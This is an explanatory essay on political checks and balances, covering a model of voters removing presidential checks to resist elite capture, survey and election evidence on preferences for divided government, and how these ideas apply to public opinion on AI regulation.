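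Their model has a poor majority and a rich minority. The majority elects a president from its own ranks, who taxes everyone and either gives the money to the poor or keeps some of it. Economists call the part he keeps rents. He cares about his own income and the incomes of the poor.

With no checks, the leader sets taxes as high as they can go, keeps the amount he wants and gives the rest to the poor. The rich would like to pay him to redistribute less. But he already has the split he likes best, so a bribe big enough to change his mind would cost the rich more than they would gain.

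Checks that stop a president from stealing revenue also make him cheaper to bribe. The legislature controls the rents, meaning any revenue left over after transfers, and won't let him have them, so he gives all the revenue to the poor. But because he has no extra income, he is tempted by bribes that a president without checks would refuse. If the rich can organize, they pay him to cut the transfers.

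Voters have to choose between losing something for certain and possibly losing much more. In an invented example, the government raises 100 in taxes and an unchecked president keeps 20, so the poor get 80. With checks, the poor get 100 if the rich fail to organize. If the rich succeed and the president cares mainly about money, the poor get nothing. When q is the probability that the rich organize, the poor are better off without checks if

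80 > 100 × (1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above 0.2. More generally, the threshold is the president's take divided by total revenue. A president who cares more about the poor sells only part of their transfers, so the formula changes, but a better-organized elite still makes voters more likely to remove the checks.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that voters always keep the checks if the rich can never influence the president, so the argument depends on a well-organized elite. It also depends on weak institutions. When q, the chance of a successful bribe, is 0.3, voters in the example remove the checks. If the country also has a court that nobody can bribe and that catches half of all corrupt deals, the chance falls to 0.15 and voters keep them. Inequality matters in a version of the model that describes politicians' motives a little differently, because a more unequal country has more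 to redistribute and the poor lose more when the rich bribe the president.

Greater influence can also hurt the rich. Better organization helps them until q crosses the threshold. Voters then remove the checks, which leaves the rich worse off than before.

### Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela

In all three countries, voters had watched presidents promise change and fail to deliver it. Ecuadorians elected Abdalá Bucaram in 1996 on a program of redistribution. He cut spending instead, and street protests forced him out within a year. A later president also abandoned a left-wing program, and an uprising removed him in 2005. Rafael Correa then campaigned against an elite that he said had kidnapped the country. "We won the elections, but not power," he told supporters. In 2008, 64% of voters approved a constitution that allowed him to dissolve the legislature and took monetary policy away from the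 central bank.

Venezuelans had a similar experience with Carlos Andrés Pérez, who brought in free-market reforms after winning on a completely different platform. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and a year later 72% of those who voted backed a constitution that reduced the legislature to one house and transferred some of its powers to the president. In 2004, the legislature expanded the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32, and after five judges resigned in protest, Chávez could nominate 17 new ones.

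In Bolivia, 61% of voters approved a stronger presidency for Evo Morales in 2009. His party lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in the constitutional assembly to get everything it wanted, including unlimited re-election. The share of Bolivians satisfied with democracy rose from 24% in 2005 to 50% in 2009, although checks on the president had weakened.

These histories fit the model's broad outline but are weaker evidence for its central step because, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, none of the presidents openly argued that checks make a president cheaper to buy off. A leader who wants more power also has reason to blame a corrupt elite, whether or not the elite is his real obstacle.

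In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues added a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries. A quarter of respondents thought a president could sometimes have good enough reason to close the congress. People who wanted the government to reduce inequality were more inclined to think so in the five countries that had removed congressional checks, by 11.9 points more than in the other countries. The model predicts this, but the partisan view could also explain it. Chávez, Correa and Morales all promised redistribution, and people who wanted it may have been happy to see their own president close a congress that opposed him.

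### Fear that AI companies will capture the government

Acemoglu and colleagues did not write about AI, so applying their model to it is an inference. In AI governance, the equivalent fear is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises.

AI companies closely resemble the organized elite in the model. They are few and wealthy, and most of the largest signed the same one-page pact with Trump in September, so they can evidently act together when it suits them. The stakes could have the same effect as inequality does in the model. The more people think they would lose from a captured regulator, the more abuse of power they should be willing to tolerate from one that the companies cannot buy. Someone who thinks this way would see a court's power to overrule the regulator, and a company's right to refuse an order, as additional ways for companies to avoid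 regulation.

One objection is that the argument concerns weakly institutionalized states, where a rich elite can buy policy and the courts don't stop it. The United States has courts that send officials to prison for taking bribes. In the model, honest and effective courts make bribes less likely to succeed, which gives voters good reason to keep the checks. The objection is strong for bribery but weaker for lobbying, which the model also covers, because a court can't punish a regulator for going easy on a company in the hope of working there one day.

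A bigger problem is that the mechanism may not apply to regulators. Checks made the president cheaper to bribe by taking away his rents. Judicial review of a regulator's decisions doesn't reduce the regulator's income, so there is no particular reason it would make the regulator cheaper to bribe.

Extra checks could still help the companies in another way, depending on which decisions need everyone's agreement. Suppose three public bodies each have a 10% chance of being under the companies' influence, independently of one another. If all three must agree to ban a dangerous model, the companies need influence over only one to block the ban, and the chance that they have it is about 27%. If all three must agree before a company can release the model, the companies need influence over all of them, and the chance is 0.1%. Someone who fears capture should therefore want few checks on a ban and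 many on a release, so fear of capture alone isn't enough reason to want a single authority for everything.

Voters in the model trust the unchecked president because he comes from the majority and wants what it wants. An unchecked president from the rich would give the poor nothing. Americans who want strict rules for AI would need similar confidence in whoever ran a powerful AI authority, and a president who praises the industry's "self-policing" gives them little reason to have it.

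Some polling is consistent with the strong-authority view. In the AI Policy Institute survey, voters preferred government-led standards over company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and mandatory government review of the most capable models over voluntary review by 65% to 22%. But none of the choices in the survey's report offered shared control or mentioned a court that could overrule the government, so people who wanted a full set of checks would probably have given the same answers as people who wanted a single strong regulator.

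Verasight got a very different result when it asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, with 43% saying the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. This seems to count against the strong-authority view, although "responsible" is ambiguous. A person could think that a company should do the safety work and take the blame for failures, and still want a regulator with the power to shut it down.

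### Danger and the form of control

According to the risk-control view, most people think AI is dangerous, support whatever seems likely to make it less so, and have never considered whether a court should be able to overrule an AI regulator. Nuclear power offers a precedent. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) describes surveys in which the public consistently rated nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and natural radon gas as much lower ones. Most radiation experts rated nuclear power as less risky than the public did, and X-rays and radon as more risky. Someone can want a nuclear plant closed because it frightens them without having any opinion about how its regulators share power.

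Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found a similar link between fear of AI and support for regulating it. Using a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, they measured perceived risk as people's average agreement with four statements, including that AI was likely to cause human extinction and that it might harm future generations. They then compared this score with support for slowing AI down and for banning its most advanced forms, controlling for people's background and their trust in the government, the companies and the technology.

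Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing AI and bans. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary around the average) in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans. For trust in government, the figures were 0.16 and 0.12. People who distrusted AI companies were also more likely to support bans, but this link disappeared once Bullock and colleagues accounted for perceived risk. We can't tell from a single survey whether people distrust the companies because they think the products are dangerous, or think the products are dangerous because they distrust the companies.

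The AI Policy Institute survey contains some of the best evidence for this view. It found that 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, though the question didn't say how the switch would work or who would control it, which could have been the president, a judge or the company itself. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate agreement, but even so, a great many people seem to have endorsed the switch without needing to know who would control it.

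Answers to the institute's questions on local data centers fit the same pattern. Given a choice between banning a data center and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters preferred the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety rules and other protections. Concern about AI also rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. The youngest group, which was the least concerned, was also the least likely to prefer required government review to voluntary review, with only half doing so.

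None of this shows that people are indifferent to who controls AI. The finding that frightened people want more regulation is consistent with all four views, and Bullock and colleagues didn't ask respondents to choose between one controller and several. People prefer required review to voluntary review, which suggests that they care at least a little about the form of control, although they may just expect voluntary review to fail.

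The comparison with nuclear power also fits more than one explanation. Slovic notes that people's acceptance of a risk depends partly on their trust in those who manage it. In Bullock and colleagues' survey, trust in government still predicted support for AI regulation after they accounted for perceived risk. Someone who cares only about safety may therefore care who is in charge, because they expect some people to be more careful than others. To distinguish this person from someone who fears concentrated power, an interviewer would have to describe two arrangements as equally safe, one with a single controller and one with several. The person who fears concentrated power would choose several controllers, while the other would have no reason to prefer either arrangement.

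### What the four views predict

The predictions below describe people with only one of these motives, though most people probably have a mixture. Asking about limits on both companies and government separates people who believe in balance from those who want a strong authority. A change of president is the best test of the partisan view, but researchers would have to ask the same question before and after it. Perceived risk is harder to interpret, because people who want a strong authority are likely to be worried about AI too.

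| View | Shared or single control | Limits on companies and government | If the party in power changes | Effect of perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Shared | Both | Answers hold | Modest; the most worried may reject sharing if they want strict rules more than divided power |
| Partisan | Single under their own party, shared under the other | On government mainly when the other party runs it | Answers flip | Small compared with party |
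| Strong-authority | Single and public | On companies, with few on government | Answers hold, unless people think the companies have captured the new government | Some, but fear of company influence matters more |
| Risk-control | Whichever seems safer | Whatever seems likely to prevent harm | Answers hold, unless people trust the new government less on safety | Large |

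## What people say when asked about divided government

In surveys since 1992, the share of Americans who favor divided government has ranged from 7% to 57%, largely because pollsters asked different questions. The highest figures include many loyal partisans who were counted as supporters of divided government.

### The usual question

The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, has asked whether it is better for one party to control both the presidency and Congress, for the Democrats and Republicans to split control, or whether it doesn't matter. The question is unconditional, meaning that it doesn't specify which party would hold which branch. Lacy and colleagues report that 40% chose split control in 1992, 51% in 2000, 57% in 2004, 44% in 2010 and 49% in 2012. Support for one-party control never rose above 32%.

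Gallup has asked a similar question since 2002 and found much less support for divided government. It asks which arrangement is better "for the country" and also lets people say it makes no difference (*Americans' Preferences for One-Party Control vs. Divided Control of Government (Trends)*). From 2002 to 2014, an average of 28% preferred divided government and 31% preferred one-party control, according to Gallup (2020). The gap widened over the next few years, and in September 2020 a record 41% preferred one-party control, while 23% preferred divided government.

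The two surveys got opposite results even in the same year. In 2012, ANES respondents favored split control by 49% to 26%, while Gallup's *Americans' Preference Shifts Toward One-Party Government* reports a 38% to 23% lead for one-party control. It isn't clear why, but the wording may have mattered. The ANES phrase, control "split between the Democrats and Republicans", may sound like cooperation, while Gallup's description of a president from one party and a Congress run by another may sound more like conflict.

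In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,520 adult citizens nearly the same question as the ANES, in a poll for The Economist. Of these, 38% preferred split control, 18% preferred one-party control and 23% said it didn't matter. The other 21% weren't sure, an answer the ANES question didn't offer. Excluding them, 48% preferred split control, close to the 49% in the 2012 ANES. The apparent fall from 49% to 38% may therefore mean only that people with no opinion could now say so.

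### How answers follow the president's party

The difference between the two parties' answers reverses whenever the presidency changes parties, which Gallup's averages obscure. In 2017, Gallup published each party's answers under three presidents, counting independents with the party they lean toward.

| President | Republicans for one-party control | Republicans for divided government | Democrats for one-party control | Democrats for divided government |
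|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush (2001–2008) | 39% | 20% | 25% | 37% |
| Barack Obama (2009–2016) | 25% | 35% | 39% | 18% |
| Donald Trump (2017) | 42% | 17% | 26% | 31% |

The two parties almost exactly swapped answers when Obama replaced Bush, and swapped back when Trump replaced Obama, as the partisan view predicts. Whoever was president, about a third of each party said it made no difference whether government was divided, and a shift of only roughly 15 points was enough to reverse the balance among the rest. Between 17% and 20% of the president's own supporters preferred divided government, even though it would weaken their side. They are the best candidates for true balancers in Gallup's figures, although some may just have been unhappy with the president.

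Support for one-party control depends on which party people expect to win as well as which party holds power now. In 2020, 43% of Democrats favored one-party control, the most Gallup had ever found among them under a Republican president. Gallup interviewed them two months before an election that many Democrats hoped would give their party the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Gallup concluded that people mostly want to maximize their own party's power and care less about which arrangement leads to better government.

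The ANES answers follow the same pattern. In 1992, when Democrats controlled Congress and were likely to keep it, 46% of George H. W. Bush's voters chose split control, against 36% of Clinton's. In 2004, when Republicans held both branches, 65% of John Kerry's voters chose it, against 52% of George W. Bush's. In 2012, 55% of Mitt Romney's voters did, against 45% of Obama's. The gap almost disappeared in the extremely close 2000 election, when Bush's voters and Al Gore's were within three points of each other.

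Party advantage explains these gaps better than it explains the overall level of support. In 2004 a majority of Bush's voters preferred split control even though their party ran the whole government. Either many Republicans wanted their president restrained, or their answers reflected something else.

Some pollsters name the president and the parties, which makes the question easier to understand but the answers harder to interpret. Ipsos' *Americans favor Republicans on key issues* (2025) describes a poll of 2,513 adults for The Washington Post in September 2025. By 53% to 42%, they preferred a Democratic Congress that would "act as a check on Trump" to a Republican one that would support his agenda. This wording mixes support for a party with support for checks on the president. The 53% includes both Democrats who would give a Democratic president a Democratic Congress and Republicans who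 distrust any president with a compliant Congress. The result also looks a lot like a rating of Trump, since 56% disapproved of him and 43% approved in the same poll.

But the 53% can't all have wanted Democratic policies. Only 32% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans on the economy, so at least a fifth of adults wanted a Democratic Congress without thinking Democrats would manage the economy better. They may have been balancers or disliked Trump. An interviewer could have distinguished the two by asking which party they would want in Congress under a Democratic president.

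Support for the courts was much less partisan. In the same Ipsos poll, 87% agreed that the administration should obey court rulings that it had acted illegally. At least about 70% of those who approved of Trump must have agreed, even if everyone else did. Graham and Svolik's experiment is a reason for caution, since many voters stuck with candidates of their own party who promised to ignore judges. But people seem more willing to accept a court's check on their own president than to accept an opposition Congress. When YouGov asked in May 2026 what Congress should do first, 59% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans chose overseeing the executive branch.

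### Asking about each branch in turn

Lacy and colleagues argue that the usual question doesn't let loyal partisans say they want their own party to control everything, so those who don't expect that outcome choose split control as the closest option. A researcher who counted them as supporters of divided government would wrongly expect them to split their votes between the parties.

Conditional questions avoid this by fixing which party holds one branch and asking about the other. Two questions ask which party should control Congress, one supposing the president is a Democrat and the other a Republican. Two more fix control of Congress and ask about the president. A loyal Democrat answers "the Democrats" every time, while a balancer's answer changes depending on which party holds the other branch. Ranking questions collect the same information by asking respondents to choose their favorite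 of the four combinations of president and Congress, then their favorite of the remaining three, and so on.

The clearest comparison comes from 2001 surveys in New Jersey and Virginia that asked the same people both kinds of question about their governor and state legislature. When the question didn't specify the governor's party, 44% preferred divided government. But when asked who should control the legislature under a Democratic governor and under a Republican one, only 9% chose the opposing party each time, while 81% chose the same party whichever party held the governorship.

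Strong partisans account for much of the difference. In Virginia, strong Democrats preferred split control to one-party control by 44% to 27%, while strong Republicans preferred one-party control by 39% to 24%. On the conditional questions, 89% of strong Democrats and 86% of strong Republicans wanted their own party in both branches. When asked the first question, about 12% of Virginians and 7% of New Jerseyans volunteered that it depended on the party, which wasn't one of the choices. Over 70% of the people who had said that control didn't matter turned out to want a particular party in charge.

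Fewer than 0.5% of respondents contradicted themselves, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Such contradictions would probably have been more common if the conditional questions had confused people and made them fall back on their party.

For national figures, Lacy and colleagues used a 2004 survey by the polling firm Knowledge Networks, which asked a random half of respondents conditional questions and the other half the ranking question. They also used ranking questions from two academic surveys, the 2008 Cooperative Congressional Election Survey (CCES) and the 2010 ANES Evaluations of Government and Society Study (EGSS). The last column of the table shows the people who preferred both kinds of divided government to both kinds of unified government, which is called a completely nonseparable preference.

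| Survey | Question | Divided government first | Completely nonseparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANES, 2004 | Unconditional | 56.8% | Unknown |
| Knowledge Networks, 2004 | Conditional | 10.1% | 1.8% |
| Knowledge Networks, 2004 | Ranking | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| CCES, 2008 | Ranking | 18.2% | 4.4% |
| EGSS, 2010 | Ranking | 30.1% | 16.3% |

In 2004 and 2008, fewer than 20% of Americans ranked any form of divided government first, and fewer than 5% had the completely nonseparable preference that is the strongest evidence of balancing. In the year the ANES figure reached its record of 57%, the figures here were 10% and 17%.

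Among the remaining supporters of divided government in 2008, the most common ranking, held by 6% of the whole sample, put a Republican president with a Democratic Congress first and unified Republican government second. In Fiorina's model, the voter at 5 ranks the outcomes this way when the president is the stronger branch. Jacobson's voters, who trust each party with a different job, could also rank them this way, so even a full ranking isn't always enough to identify a voter's motive.

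### The high figures for 2010

The share of respondents with a completely nonseparable preference for divided government nearly quadrupled between the 2008 and 2010 surveys, but much of that rise probably came from the order of the answers. The 2004 and 2008 surveys listed the four outcomes in random order. The 2010 survey listed the two divided outcomes first for half of the respondents and the two unified outcomes first for the other half. When the divided outcomes came first, 36% of respondents preferred divided government, compared with 26% when they came last.

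This layout was particularly bad for measuring balancers. Someone who clicked straight down the list without thinking would have ranked both divided outcomes above both unified ones in one half of the sample, and the reverse in the other half, so either way they would have appeared to have a completely nonseparable preference. With a fully random order, only a third of these careless rankings would appear completely nonseparable. Careless answers would also explain why completely nonseparable support for unified government rose from 1.2% in 2008 to 5.3% in 2010.

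Order can't explain the whole increase, because even the 26% is well above the 18% of 2008. Lacy and colleagues think support did rise somewhat, since 2010 was a midterm year in which an unpopular president's party controlled both houses. Among respondents with nonseparable preferences for divided government, 22.5% approved of Obama and 47% disapproved, compared with 31% and 43% in the whole sample. So some of the new balancers may have wanted a check on Obama in particular.

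### Fewer supporters by 2024

Polls before presidential elections point to a decline since then. Gallup's *Voters Not Eager for One-Party Control of Government* reports that in October 2008, most registered voters wanted a Democratic Congress if John McCain won the presidency, but they were evenly divided over which party should control Congress if Obama won. Some people's answers evidently depended on who would be president.

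Sixteen years later, voters' choices for Congress hardly depended on who would be president. YouGov's *Preferences for Divided Government* (2024) describes a survey of 1,006 registered voters shortly before the election. If they knew that Kamala Harris would be president, 46% would vote for a Democrat for Congress and 46% for a Republican. If they knew it would be Trump, the figures were 44% and 46%. Democrats were slightly less likely to vote for their own party's candidate under Trump than under Harris, which is the opposite of balancing. Asked to choose among the four combinations of president and Congress, 4% preferred Harris with a Republican Congress and 3% preferred Trump with a Democratic one.

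That 7% isn't strictly comparable with the 18% from 2008, partly because YouGov let people say they weren't sure. If the decline is real, it seems to conflict with policy balancing, which predicts that more voters will want divided government as the parties move apart. The theory could still be right if voters have moved apart too, leaving fewer people in the middle.

YouGov also asked how favorably people would view each result. Among Trump's supporters, 82% viewed a Harris presidency with a Democratic Congress very unfavorably, but only 27% felt that way about Harris with a Republican Congress. Harris's supporters also disliked a Trump presidency much less if Democrats controlled Congress. Divided government was almost nobody's first choice, but many people who dreaded complete victory by the other side found it a tolerable second choice, which helps explain why the unconditional question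 produces such high figures.

For these people, choosing split control is a kind of insurance, because under "one party controls both" the party might be the wrong one. They would give their own party everything if they could, so they don't favor balance for its own sake. But their choice is meaningful, because someone can hope to win every office and still prefer rules under which nobody holds all of them.

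### Whether supporters vote for it

Some people who said they preferred divided government acted on that preference. In the 2004 survey, Lacy and colleagues asked people before the election what they wanted and afterwards how they had voted. Only 6% of those who hadn't ranked divided government first reported voting for different parties for president and the House, compared with 27% of those who had in the half of the survey that answered conditional questions and 53% in the half that ranked outcomes.

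Among people with completely nonseparable preferences, ticket-splitting was 30% in one half and 82% in the other. Both figures deserve little weight because the analyses covered only 227 and 232 voters. If the share with this preference was the same as in the full survey, each percentage describes about four people.

The 2008 results are more robust. Among 507 voters, a preference for divided government raised the probability of splitting a ticket by 31 percentage points, after controlling for strength of party loyalty and whether the local House member belonged to the other party. That was more than twice the effect of having a House member from the other party, which is one of the best-known reasons for splitting a ticket.

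At the 2010 midterm, 32% of voters with nonseparable preferences for divided government chose different parties for the House and Senate, compared with 15% of Democratic partisans and 7% of Republican ones. Among those with nonseparable preferences, 74% wanted different parties to control the two houses and only 17% wanted Republicans to control both, even though a straight Republican vote was the more obvious way to restrain a Democratic president. Lacy and colleagues take this as a sign that these voters were motivated by power dispersion, the wish to keep either party from gaining too much power. That is plausible, though a moderate who liked half of Obama's program might also have wanted only one house to oppose him.

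The surveys can't show whether people preferred divided government before they planned to split their tickets. Someone who had already decided to vote for McCain and for a popular local Democrat might tell an interviewer in September that they preferred a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. Accounting for incumbency solves only part of this problem, because the voter may like a challenger.

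### Why earlier studies found nothing

Several researchers had looked for this connection and failed to find it. In 1997 Sigelman, Wahlbeck and Buell reported that people who chose divided government on the 1992 ANES question were no more likely than others to split their tickets. According to *The Jeffords Switch and Public Support for Divided Government*, they concluded that the question measured a "non-attitude", an answer people give about a complicated matter they have barely considered.

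Burden and Kimball (2002), in *Why Americans Split Their Tickets*, went further and argued that voters create divided government by accident. They used surveys, election returns and statistical estimates of ticket-splitting in every House and Senate election from 1952 to 1996. In their account, voters prefer centrist candidates and don't want to combine two extreme ones. When a Democrat and a Republican take similar positions, voters decide on other grounds, such as the candidates' personal qualities, and often split their tickets as a result. Incumbents' growing advantages and the rising importance of campaign money increased ticket-splitting. This is nearly the opposite of Fiorina's theory, in which voters split their tickets because the parties are far apart.

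Lacy and colleagues blame the earlier measures. Their argument can be checked with rough numbers from the half of the 2004 survey's respondents who answered conditional questions. Suppose 10 of 100 voters want divided government and 27% of them split their tickets, while 6% of the other 90 do. Now suppose 50 voters choose split control on the usual question, including the 10 real supporters and 40 partisans. About 10% of those 50 will split their tickets, compared with 6% of everyone else. The true gap of 21 points shrinks to 4, which a researcher could easily miss.

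With the numbers from the ranking half, however, the same calculation leaves a gap of about 16 points, which would be hard to overlook. Lewis-Beck and Nadeau also found a link to ticket-splitting even when they used unconditional questions. So bad measurement probably explains some of the null results but may not explain them all.

Other studies, including Alvarez and Schousen's, inferred who wanted balance from where people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. This is worse than asking an imperfect question, because people with no opinion often choose the middle of the scale, where they look like Fiorina's moderates. *The Jeffords Switch* has the same weakness. It examines how Americans reacted in 2001 when Senator James Jeffords of Vermont left the Republican Party and gave Democrats control of the Senate. Nationally, 87% of Democrats approved and about three-quarters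 of Republicans disapproved. In Vermont, moderates who saw a difference between the parties should have been the most likely to welcome a check on the president, but they were no more likely to approve than other respondents. Party clearly mattered most, but the moderates could have included a few people who wanted balance alongside others who had no view at all.

Studies that looked directly for nonseparable preferences have found more support for the theory. *Party Balancing and Voting for Congress*, for example, found strong evidence that balancing affected congressional votes in 1996.

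Burden and Kimball may still be right about most ticket-splitting. On the 2004 figures, if voters resembled the full sample, people who wanted divided government cast between a third and two-thirds of the split tickets. People who wanted one party in charge cast the rest. A small group of deliberate balancers can exist, and can matter in a close election, even if incumbency and money explain much of what happens in other elections.

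### What this means for questions about control

A survey that offers only "split" or "single" control will overcount balancers, and so would a similar survey about AI. Someone who wants a strict government regulator may choose "shared" control because companies now make most of the decisions, much as Kerry's voters chose split control when Republicans ran Washington. An interviewer could distinguish these people from balancers by asking two questions. If companies normally decide when to release a model, should the government be able to stop them? If the government normally decides, should companies be able to challenge its decision in court? Someone who answers yes only to the first question wants the government in charge, while someone who answers yes to both wants each to restrain the other.

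In elections, most of the overcount comes from party loyalty. It might be smaller for AI because few people are as attached to OpenAI as strong Democrats are to their party. But more people may lack an opinion, so the order of the answers and the presence of a "not sure" option could matter more. Researchers would also need to ask about control without naming the president or the company. People who want a check only in case the wrong person takes charge will seem to want none if the question tells them that someone they trust is in charge.

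## What election results show about balancing

Election results don't depend on how an interviewer words a question, so they offer a separate test of whether people balance. If some voters want control divided, a party that wins an important office should then lose support in elections for other offices. Parties generally do, but balancing is only one of several possible reasons.

### Comparing close races

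Suppose a state elects a Democratic governor in a landslide, and two years later the Democrats lose seats in its legislature. Voters may have been balancing. The governor's popularity may also have helped weaker Democratic candidates win seats, an effect known as coattails, and those candidates may then have lost without the governor on the ballot. Or the first election may have been unusually good for Democrats and the second ordinary, which statisticians call reversion to the mean.

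Regression discontinuity deals with these alternatives by comparing places where a party barely won with places where it barely lost. *On the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design for Estimating Electoral Effects* (Eggers et al., 2015) explains the method with a scholarship example. Students whose test scores just earned them the scholarship are very similar to students who just missed it, so if the recipients do better later, the scholarship is probably the reason.

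States where the Democrat narrowly won the governorship, for example with 50.2% of the vote, are very similar to states where the Democrat narrowly lost, for example with 49.8%. Chance events such as rain on election day could have reversed either result. If the two groups of states vote differently afterwards, the governor's party is the likely cause.

In *Gubernatorial Midterm Slumps*, Folke and Snyder (2012) applied this method to state legislatures and found that the governor's party lost an average of about 3.5 percentage points of seat share at the next midterm, or three or four seats in a chamber of 100. Coattails can't explain the loss, because a candidate who wins by a few hundred votes has helped the party's other candidates no more than one who loses by as few. Reversion to the mean can't explain it either, because the party did equally well in the states where it narrowly won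 the governorship and the states where it narrowly lost. The design also rules out anticipatory balancing, in which voters who expect one party to win the governorship vote for the other party's legislative candidates on the same day. Voters can't be confident who will win a race that close.

Folke and Snyder attribute a large share of the variation in the slump's size across elections to crude partisan balancing and voters' judgment of the state's economy, in about equal parts. Much of what looks like a wish to divide power may therefore be dissatisfaction with the economy.

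### Governors and presidential candidates

*A Gubernatorial Helping Hand?* (Erikson, Folke and Snyder, 2015) found that having a governor of the same party, rather than the other party, lowered a presidential candidate's share of the state's vote by 3 to 4 percentage points. Political commentators often assume the opposite. After Republicans won many governorships in 2010, some commentators predicted on television that the new governors would help the party win the presidency in 2012.

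The 2014 working-paper version used elections from 1882 to 2012 and looked only at governors who still had time left in office, usually two years. A simple comparison of all 669 cases showed almost no difference in the presidential vote between states with Democratic and Republican governors. States that are becoming more Democratic tend to elect Democratic governors and also vote for Democratic presidents, which hides the penalty to the governor's party. Comparing close governor's races revealed a penalty of 2.4 to 4.5 points, depending on the definition of "close" and the statistical model. Outside the South after the Second World War, the penalty ranged from 3.2 to 4.8 points.

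Erikson and colleagues also ran placebo tests, which look for effects that can't exist. For example, a governor elected in 2010 can't have influenced the 2008 presidential vote, so finding such an influence would mean the method was faulty. They found no sign of effects on earlier presidential votes, earlier governor's races or earlier control of the legislature.

Erikson and colleagues also checked states that elect a governor on the same day as the president, where the outgoing governor's party should hardly matter to a voter who is looking ahead. Their estimates for these states run from 1.6 to 2.8 points, more than half the size of the matching estimates in the main analysis. They call these effects small and statistically insignificant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a full-sized penalty. Some of the penalty may therefore be a reaction to what the governor has already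 done.

Erikson and colleagues use taxes to explain why a voter might balance a governor against a president, even though the two hold different jobs. In an invented example, a voter earns 100. A Republican governor takes 10 in state tax and a Democratic governor takes 20. A Republican president takes 20 in federal tax, and a Democratic president takes 30 but provides more services.

Under the Republican governor, choosing the Democratic president reduces the voter's remaining income from 70 to 60, a loss of about 14%. Under the Democratic governor, the same choice reduces it from 60 to 50, a loss of about 17%. A voter who would give up at most 15% of their remaining income for the extra services picks the Democratic president in the first case and the Republican in the second. This preference is nonseparable because the voter wants a certain total amount of government, not because they fear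 concentrated power.

Survey data suggest that independents balance more than partisans do. Erikson and colleagues studied 4,221 voters from the American National Election Studies between 1952 and 2008, all in states outside the South where the last governor's race had been close. Among independents, including those who leaned toward a party, having a governor from the same party lowered a presidential candidate's support by about 19 points. Among partisans, the drop was about 1 point and not statistically significant. This fits the survey answers in which strong partisans wanted their own party to control everything.

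The penalty was also larger among voters who knew a lot about politics (8.4 points) than among those who knew less (3.9 points). Erikson and colleagues see this as support for balancing, because it takes some knowledge to think about how two offices combine. However, the two margins of error overlap a great deal, so the difference could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it may not reflect balancing, because well-informed independents are also the people most likely to notice a governor's mistakes.

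The historical evidence for balancing is also mixed. Erikson and colleagues found no penalty between 1882 and 1932, when both parties had progressive and conservative wings. They point out that voters had less reason to balance when they could infer little about a governor's policies from the governor's party. But the estimate for that period comes from only 59 close races and has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the study could have missed a 4-point penalty.

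### Punishing a party or balancing it

Regression discontinuity studies use close races to estimate the effect of winning office, but winning changes several things at once. The new governor gains power, makes unpopular decisions and gets blamed when a factory closes. Voters who think the party has too much power and voters who are angry about the factory will both vote against it next time. The method can't distinguish these motives because both follow from the same win.

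Erikson and colleagues mention other possible explanations, including that governors schedule unpopular decisions for years when they aren't on the ballot, or that a party grows complacent after winning and does less to turn out its supporters. In 2014 they wrote that the reason for the penalty "remains an open question". The published article calls a form of ideological balancing the likely explanation, which seems a little too confident given how many of these alternatives have not been ruled out.

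Weber's study of House elections from 1956 to 2018 separates balancing from voting to send the president a message. Unlike a balancer, someone sending a message must have a complaint, and may not want the opposition to win Congress. If enough people vote this way, the opposition wins Congress anyway, and the country appears to have chosen divided government.

In *Divided We Vote*, Calcagno and Lopez (2012) used 30 years of data from the American states to study when voters choose divided government. They found only conditional support for Alesina and Rosenthal's theory that voters divide control to moderate policy. Voters moved toward divided government after state spending rose relative to tax revenue, but toward unified government after incomes fell and unemployment rose. People may want politicians to restrain one another when the danger is overspending, but prefer a government that can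 act in a recession.

*Balancing in the States*, a conference paper on elections from 1978 to 2006, found balancing in state legislatures in some years, but no sign of it in presidential election years. The governor's approval rating also mattered under some conditions. Voters in a presidential year may be thinking mostly about the presidency, or the higher turnout may bring in people who pay little attention to state government.

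### German state elections

German elections make it easier to separate punishment from balancing. Germans elect the Bundestag, the lower house of the federal parliament, and its majority chooses the chancellor. The upper house, the Bundesrat, represents the state governments. About 55% of bills need its consent, including almost all major ones. State elections take place at different times, and each one can change whether the federal government has to bargain with the opposition.

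If voters want balance, they should turn against the federal governing parties in state elections mainly when those parties control both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, because the government already has to compromise once the opposition controls the Bundesrat. Voters who just want to punish the federal government can do so in any state election, whoever controls the Bundesrat.

Kern and Hainmueller (2006), in *Electoral Balancing, Divided Government and 'Midterm' Loss in German Elections*, tested for balancing in West German state elections from 1949 to 2004. They accounted for each party's previous result, turnout, and anything that affected all parties in a particular year. Belonging to the federal government reduced a party's vote share by about 4.1 percentage points when the government controlled both houses, but by only about 1.3 points when it didn't. Neither turnout nor the economic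 measures they added in further tests had a systematic effect.

The gap between the two situations was large in most versions of their analysis, but not in all of them.

| Analysis | Loss when the government controls both houses | Loss when control is divided |
|---|---|---|
| All parties | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Two largest parties | 4.4 points | 0.8 points |
| All parties, leaving out the 1966–69 grand coalition | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
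| Two largest parties, weighted by state population | 2.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Two largest parties, weighted by population, with economic measures | 6.1 points | 0.7-point gain |

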